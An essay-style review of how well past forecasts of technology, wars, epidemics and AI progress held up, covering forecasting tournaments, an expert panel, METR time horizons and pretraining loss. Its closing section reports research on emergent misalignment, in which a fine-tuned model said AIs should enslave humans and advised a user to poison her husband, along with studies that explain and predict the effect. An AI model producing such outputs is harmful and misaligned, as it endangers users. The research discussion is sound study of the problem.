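AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends and found quite a few. The trends came from about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The investigation measured each jump by how many years early it came, given the previous rate of progress. For example, say a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years instead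 of five, so the jump is 95 years.

Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a century. In many cases the earlier trend was too irregular for the researchers to be sure that there had been a real break from it. They judged that only ten events had clearly produced a jump of more than a century, and Grace (2020) reported another five that had clearly produced jumps of ten to a hundred years. Nuclear weapons produced a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per kilogram of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, produced a jump of about 2,085 years in message speed.

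These rates are much higher than we should expect for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that 12 of a separate list of 50 technologies seemed to have had big jumps. Its author guessed that about four would still count after a closer look, and thought even four might be too many.

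The number of years also depends on what the analyst thinks the earlier trend was. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing faster than exponentially. Slow trends also produce very large numbers. The Eiffel Tower counts as a jump of about 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure ever built, even though its height surprised nobody who had seen the plans.

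A jump in a technical measure may also have little effect on the outcome people care about. When penicillin arrived, AI Impacts found no drop in American syphilis deaths equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It also found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

### Wars and epidemics

Most of the forecasts so far concern things that people set out to make. Wars and epidemics have no such plan behind them, and researchers try to estimate how often disasters of each size occur rather than predict particular ones.

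In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb examined conflicts over the past two thousand years and found no memory in the gaps between large wars, so a long peace is not evidence that a war is overdue or has become less likely. In *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, Cirillo says the tail exponent for war deaths is often below 1, which makes the mathematical average infinite. The real average is finite because the world's population limits how many people a war can kill, but it is very hard to estimate.

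Cirillo and Taleb take their results as evidence against the claim that the world has become more peaceful. Taleb writes that the risk of violent conflict has not been decreasing, and that people underestimate it when they look at year-on-year changes in the average. His first claim goes further than the data allow. In *Forecasting*, Cirillo writes that large wars come so far apart that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. If so, the record cannot yet show whether the risk of war has declined or stayed the same.

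For epidemics the exponent may be lower still. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied major outbreaks over about 2,500 years and concluded that their death tolls are extremely fat-tailed. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, refitted the data. A power law with an exponent of 0.344 described outbreaks with more than about 33,000 deaths, which means that an epidemic ten times as deadly is only 2.2 times rarer. But a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, also fitted well. The two are nearly indistinguishable where there are plenty of cases. They differ a great deal where there are hardly any, as these chances calculated from Corral's figures show:

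| An epidemic that kills 33,000 people goes on to kill more than | Power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 14% | 11% |
| 100 million | 6.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 billion | 2.9% | 0.4% |

I would not take any of these percentages literally, least of all those in the last row, which extrapolate beyond anything on record.

 

Historians are also more likely to have recorded large ancient epidemics than small ones, which could make the tail look fatter than it was. But both curves still allow for disasters far larger than the typical one. The size of a catastrophe as large as a world war or a great plague would therefore not be enough to support the novelty view.

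Some political risks are easier to predict, at least in relative terms. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or see their borders change over the next 5, 10 or 25 years. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives accuracy scores from the same data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the forecaster always rated the cases where the event happened as riskier than those where it did not. Specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on nuclear weapons 25 years ahead. The score for border changes only five years ahead was 0.86.

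These results are better than Tetlock's earlier view would suggest. Open Philanthropy quotes him as saying that nobody can predict geopolitics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". But the new study deliberately covers things that seldom change, and a forecaster can do well on nuclear weapons by knowing which few governments have the means and the motive. Ranking countries by risk is also much easier than predicting when something will happen.

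### Nuclear energy

On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt to warn him that nuclear weapons might be possible, and six years later the United States used two.

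Häggström (2026) tells this story in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* to answer the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who had argued that there is no rational basis for worrying about AI smarter than people because nobody can say exactly how a machine would build it. He replies that the same reasoning would have dismissed the 1939 letter, since nobody then knew how to build a bomb. His reply seems right. Szilard could not have supplied a design in 1933, but he had identified the mechanism, and by 1939 physicists knew enough to tell a president what the danger was.

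The case is less encouraging for anyone who has to decide which expert to believe. An official who consulted the most eminent nuclear physicist in 1933 would have got the wrong answer. Past trends would not have helped, since explosives had been improving so slowly that the bomb arrived about 7,000 years earlier than the trend implied. We also remember Szilard because he was right. Other people must have been equally confident about technologies that never came, and without knowing how many, we cannot tell how much weight such a warning deserved at the time.

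Forecasters continued to be wrong about nuclear energy after it was developed. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Solar panels, which came into use at almost the same time, became more than 2,000 times cheaper. Most experts had not expected nuclear energy to work at all, and many of its supporters had not expected it to stay expensive. Neither surprise required a nonhuman mind, which is what the amplification view would lead us to expect.

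### Capabilities and consequences

Most of this evidence covers how fast capabilities advance, and very little covers the other two things people try to predict about AI.

| What people try to predict | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What a given system will do | None of these studies | Tests of individual machines |
| How fast capability advances | Fye and colleagues, Albright, Kott and Perconti, Farmer and Lafond, most of AI Impacts' trends, and Mullins on technology | Inventions that nobody predicted |
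| What society becomes | Mullins on population and the economy, Tetlock and colleagues on borders and nuclear weapons, Cirillo and Taleb on wars and epidemics | Changes that nobody thought to ask about |

Some kinds of social forecast do about as well as technical ones. In Mullins's sample, 41 per cent of population forecasts succeeded, compared with 37 per cent for technology and 19 per cent (17 of 91) for economics. Population is probably easier to forecast than the economy because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born, while an economy can change course within months.

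The record before advanced AI combines fairly smooth cost curves with social changes that few people foresaw. The evidence for the curves is much better, since for the social changes we mostly have examples. One of the more telling examples happens to come from Mullins's data. Several of the old documents contained forecasts about the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, which no longer existed when the forecasts were checked. A reviewer can mark such a forecast wrong or reinterpret it to fit the successor states, but neither score shows that the forecasters had assumed the countries would survive.

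## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Forecasts about AI are easier to check than most old technology forecasts, because recent surveys usually collect numerical forecasts with deadlines. The novelty view depends on comparing errors on AI with errors on other subjects, and this can be done roughly because some of the survey respondents have forecast both.

### The 2022 tournament

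In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war or superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions, and 38 of these had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability they had given to what AI went on to achieve:

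| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Anyone who underestimated how fast language models in general would improve would have missed all four outcomes, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

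Participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 megatonnes that year, while superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 megatonnes and domain experts' was 0.60.

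We cannot rank exactly how hard the two subjects were to predict, because the AI figures are probabilities and the climate figures are quantities. Still, the carbon capture forecasts were so far off that the tournament gives little reason to think AI was harder to predict. People seem to have underestimated the pace of AI and overestimated the pace of carbon capture. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This may reflect experts' general optimism about their own fields more than any special insight into AI.

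Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Still, the typical participant's prediction horizon was no more than about three years on these questions, which covered bioweapons and nuclear weapons as well as AI.

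The participants had some skill. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

The organisers had also hoped that people with opposing views would persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's mind, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk, so we can't tell from the results so far whose estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe to trust.

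### The expert panel

The Institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has asked the same people for new forecasts roughly every month since June 2025. Of its 339 experts, the largest group, 119 people, works on AI policy, and the rest are computer scientists, economists and people in the AI industry (Tetlock and Karger, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

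Panellists give a range for each quantity as well as a central forecast, so the organisers can separate disagreement from individual doubt:

total variance = variance of the experts' central forecasts + average variance within each expert's own forecast

In a summary of the panel's first results, Victoria Bazir attributes 51 per cent of the variance in forecasts to disagreement between experts. Someone who consulted only one expert would therefore see about half the variance, and typically a range about 70 per cent as wide as it should be (the square root of 0.49). The experts' professions explain little of the disagreement. When the organisers compared the expert groups with one another on each question, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not much more than chance would produce.

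Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used a similar method to find out why experts disagree about the economy. They asked for forecasts of American growth and employment under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Most of the disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less came from beliefs about how soon it would arrive. Economists' forecasts also varied much more under rapid progress. These findings fit Pohl's remark about the automobile and the traffic jam, but they are evidence about opinions, since nobody can yet say which economists were right.

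### A disputed question

One of the panel's most quoted results came from a question whose answers were not clearly probabilities. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would then say each description best matched what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent. The Institute at first reported this as a 23 per cent chance that AI would write prize-worthy novels, find new cures for cancer and outcompete every human software engineer.

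Critics on an online forum raised two objections to this. The first was that reality could be closer to the rapid description than to the other two without matching all of it. The second was that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. A panellist who saw a 51 per cent chance of progress so dramatic that everyone would choose "rapid" could not tell whether to answer 51 or 100.

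The critics also thought the description of slow progress assumed a great deal of progress, because in it AI does about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. One of the panel's organisers replied that some respondents believed AI had already reached that level. The organiser also defended reading the answers as probabilities, provided the words "best matching" were added, but the Institute rewrote the result to match the question's wording. When Karger and colleagues used much the same scenarios with economists, they asked directly for probabilities, and on average the economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4 per cent probability.

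### Two Millennium Prize Problems

A less ambiguous question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians had solved one before the panel began. In 2025 the panel asked how likely AI was to solve another or to assist substantially in solving it. The median expert said 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said at least 50 per cent and another quarter said 10 per cent or less.

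In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time. An internal OpenAI system produced the proof, which is written in a form that a computer can check. Ten weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof by working with the company's Claude model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

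Forecasts from several sources had pointed to later dates:

- On the public forecasting site Metaculus, Metaculus (2021) shows a median of July 2030 for the next solution to any Millennium problem, by a person or a machine.
- In response to isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, 230 forecasters gave a 38 per cent chance that AI would be responsible.
- A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Its median was December 2035.
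- After Navier–Stokes, the panel's superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve a further Millennium problem by the end of 2026, Williams reports.
- The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

OpenAI's own researchers were surprised too. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company set its model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, running up to 10,000 copies at once. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

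One event cannot refute a forecast of 10 per cent, since such events should happen one time in ten. The short gap between the first and second solutions is more informative. The panel's 2025 medians imply a chance of roughly 4 to 7 per cent a year. If solutions arrived independently at that rate, a second would follow within ten weeks only about 1 per cent of the time. It seems more likely that AI systems at two companies had become good enough to solve several such problems at about the same time. Forecasters who know that a threshold exists but not where it lies should expect long periods without results, followed by clusters of them.

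The largest forecasting errors have come in mathematics, which fits both the novelty view and the amplification view. The novelty view predicts that errors will grow as AI passes the forecasters' own ability, and in mathematics AI has overtaken nearly everyone. The amplification view predicts large errors in fast-changing fields, and AI has improved unusually fast in mathematics because a computer can check the answers and developers can train on them. To tell the two views apart, researchers would need a field in which AI had passed human ability slowly.

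Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, may have proved the Riemann hypothesis at about the same time. He had shown colleagues a 900-page draft proof months before Alpöge's announcement, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, forecasters who expected the problem to last for decades underestimated human mathematicians as well as AI.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts one year ahead have done better on some subjects. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews 413 people's forecasts for 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. People who expected AI to beat humans at every cognitive task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Two of the project's staff, who tend to expect fast progress,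 finished in the top 20, but they and a colleague overestimated progress on some of the benchmarks.

These results look better than the tournament's, partly because the deadline was closer and partly because people who volunteer for a survey about AI probably follow the subject. They also show that forecasts can be too high. The errors on revenue and public interest suggest that consequences were harder to predict than test scores, even within a year.

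The expert panel's forecast for a coding test was less accurate. Late in 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14 per cent in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score expected for the end of 2030 soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. Four earlier models had already solved three different problems between them.

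In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

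The forecasts were close to what an older trend implied. METR had estimated in 2025 that time horizons double about every 7 months. Starting from 1.5 hours and continuing for the 8.4 months to the end of 2026 gives

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

which is the experts' median. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR now estimates, the same calculation gives about 7.5 hours. The panellists may have reached 3.4 hours in some other way, but trend extrapolation with an out-of-date slope would have produced the same error.

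The experts' forecasts implied that progress would continue at the old pace for a few months and then become several times slower. The median expert did not expect a horizon of 8 hours at 80 per cent success until 2030. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 would mean doubling about once every two and a half to three years. Even the old trend would have reached 8 hours in the second half of 2027.

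Panellists have since raised their expectations slightly. They were asked again how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards rank 7 and electricity 8. Over nine months the average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Forecasters who use evidence fully should be as likely to revise down as up, so a long run of upward revisions would show that they were reacting too slowly, but two surveys are too few to establish this.

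### METR's trend line

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025), which defined it as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The best models of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

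Someone who relied on a 7-month doubling time in March 2025 would have predicted about 7 hours for November 2026, but AI had reached 27 hours by then. The old trend would have taken about 33 months to reach 27 hours, and AI took 20. Fye and colleagues would have counted a forecast that was off by 40 per cent of its length as a failure, but most of the short-range forecasts they checked for earlier technologies also failed, so this miss was ordinary by comparison.

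The newer slope has held up better. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an update METR released early in 2026, put the pace at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same figure METR reported in November. The two estimates share some of the same models, so some agreement is expected. The commentary also forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure does not show this slowdown yet.

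The growth rate is also more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times, such as those caused by ignoring people who failed a task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong as well, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

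Forecasters can be right about the trend in benchmark results and still expect AI to do a whole job sooner than it will, because the trend may be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful.

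### The fall in pretraining loss

The most dramatic break in a trend comes from the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers measure its success by the loss:

loss = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower loss is better. If a model gave every correct piece a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same thing differently, as e raised to the power of the loss, and would be 2 in this case.

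In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

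Nine months is a short record, and delayed progress arriving all at once could look the same. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it had been unable to use. In this account, the earlier trend was unusually flat and the later one unusually steep, so extending either would be misleading. The explanation is plausible. If it is right, the fall in losses should slow once OpenAI has caught up, which outsiders can check if the company keeps publishing its losses.

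Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on why the loss data break their trend while two broad indexes of capability do not. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

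Loss and capability scores had diverged before. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training but does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. A forecaster who relied only on loss would have missed o3's gain, and might have expected a jump in capability after the 2026 break that the indexes do not show.

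### Acceleration or novelty

The Epoch index sped up well before the loss data changed direction. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the index's slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and was about constant before and after.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Doubled about every 7 months | Doubles about every 3.6 months | Around 2024 |
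| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly steady | About twice as fast | Mid-to-late 2024 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fell 0.022 a year | Falls 0.156 a year | February 2026 |
| WeirdML V2, a coding test | Steady | No change | None found |

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the 2024 acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at the time. Of the four measures Epoch examined, only WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits.

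Nostalgebraist also separates the index by company and finds that OpenAI and Anthropic each had one speed-up of about twofold, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with its research. Nostalgebraist suggests it may instead be the same speed-up from reasoning models, a year later, since OpenAI's can be explained without AI agents doing research. If that is right, a new training method made progress faster and companies adopted it at different times, as manufacturers have done with many other inventions.

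AI's contribution to research is hard for outsiders to check. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

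Even a confirmed twofold speed-up would fit the amplification view, under which old trends can become steeper. For the novelty view to hold, trends must break without settling on a slope that forecasters can use. So far, the time horizon and the Epoch index have instead changed pace and then followed a new trend for long enough to be useful. The break in the loss data is too recent to show whether they will also settle.

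A steady trend can also coexist with surprises like the Riemann proof. METR can predict roughly when models will complete tasks that take a person a week, because people have done such tasks and METR can time them. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody knew how long a proof would take a person. The same is true of any discovery that people have not yet made, so a better estimate of the doubling time would not be enough to predict when models will make it.

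## Experiments on whether AI behaviour can be predicted

Researchers can train an AI model again from a different starting point, or ask it the same question thousands of times, whereas nobody can rerun the twentieth century to see how often a world war occurs. Their findings depend heavily on what they measure. The average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers train larger models, but particular abilities and habits sometimes appear without warning.

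### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Researchers call the smooth curve a scaling law. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give its usual form, citing work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022:

L(N) ∝ N^(−α)

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and α is an exponent that developers estimate from models they have already trained. If α were 0.1, every tenfold increase in parameters would cut the loss by about 21 per cent. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and computing power. Developers can therefore train a few small models and estimate the loss of a large one before building it. The law links loss to size, not dates, so it does not conflict with METR's finding that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster since February 2026.

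The loss is an average over a lot of text, so it reveals little about any one skill. If long addition made up one word in ten thousand, a model could go from hopeless to perfect at it and the loss would hardly change.

In 2022 Wei and colleagues argued that language models gain some abilities abruptly once they reach a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these jumps were a "mirage" caused by all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent. Its chance of getting the whole number right then goes from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. A forecaster who had tracked single digits could have predicted this jump, though it still matters to anyone who needs the whole number.

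In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that both sides missed the role of luck. Training starts from random numbers determined by a "seed", and researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues used hundreds of different seeds to train small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that mostly could not. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

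A single run at each size can therefore mislead. Suppose 30 per cent of runs succeed at one size and 70 per cent at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see a sudden breakthrough 49 per cent of the time and no change 42 per cent of the time. In the remaining 9 per cent, the larger model will seem to have lost the ability.

The same thing happened with Qwen2.5, a family of real language models. Zhao and colleagues reset part of the final layers and retrained each model from 80 seeds on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, runs of the smaller model split into a group that scored almost zero and a group that scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Runs of the larger model reliably fell in the higher-scoring group. The split also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring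 cannot fully explain it. But the ability that separated the groups was modest, consisting mainly of answering in multiple-choice format.

A researcher who can afford 80 training runs faces what Knight called risk, because the runs form a group of similar cases. The developer of a very large model can rarely afford to repeat the training, so they face something closer to uncertainty about the same event. This does not support the novelty view, because the randomness is unrelated to how capable the model is.

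### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a stranger result while studying how well models can describe their own habits. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples. The set held 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw, and none of the code was labelled as insecure. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to poison him.

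Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the team discovered this by accident, after the model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. The model gave malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set of 48, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The lower rate is the fairer one because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the team fixed the larger set in advance but picked the eight questions afterwards for their interesting answers.

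Betley and colleagues also tested whether other researchers would have expected the result. Before publishing, they mixed their real findings into a long list of possible ones and asked researchers how surprising each would be. According to their summary, quoted in Boing Boing (2025), respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This is better evidence than most claims of surprise, because hindsight cannot easily influence people who do not know which results are real. But the survey covered an experiment that had already surprised Betley and colleagues, who might not have run a survey if the result had been dull. To compare AI with other fields, we would need similar surveys of ordinary experiments in, say, chemistry.

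Within months, researchers at OpenAI had part of an explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, and looked for ones that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They found ten that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. One, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. In some cases, its activity rose before the model's answers showed any misalignment. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment.

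The features seem to come from human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features in four other models, and kept finding stories about villains and domination. On this account, the model had already learned how villains talk, and training on insecure code made it more likely to talk like one.

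Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model adopts an evil persona, and offer a way to predict emergent misalignment before fine-tuning. They used the original model's internal representations to measure the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the average of the planned training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to produce more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

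The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates the typical correlation, because Li and colleagues report the layer of each model where it was strongest, though the pattern also appeared in many other layers. A more serious limit is that distance predicts where misalignment will show up if it occurs, not whether it will occur. Code with and without security flaws could be about equally far from a question about husbands, so Betley's team could not have used distance alone to predict that flawed code was dangerous.

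Other researchers have found that the effect is fragile:

- Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Three more showed it with one random seed and not with another.
- They also found that it appeared late in training. In five of the seven cases where it occurred, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90 per cent of the skill the model was supposed to learn.
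- Li and colleagues rewrote the same training content in a different format, such as medical advice in the form of code, and misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average.
- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces an apparently instant cure largely to the length of the responses in the training data.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still dispute why such narrow training has such broad effects. Even so, they can now reproduce the effect, often reverse it and partly predict it, which weakens emergent misalignment as evidence for the novelty view. Larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity), and the only open models to show the effect consistently had more than 200 billion parameters. This is the finding that most supports the novelty view, because testing may not keep up if more capable models go wrong in more ways. But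 the models in these experiments were repeating threats familiar from thrillers, which is far from inventing a strategy that no tester had thought of.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Even the misaligned models gave malicious answers only some of the time. This matters for prediction, because a system that always makes the same mistake needs a different forecast from one that makes a different mistake on every run. Hägele and colleagues measure the difference by splitting error into two parts:

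error = bias² + variance

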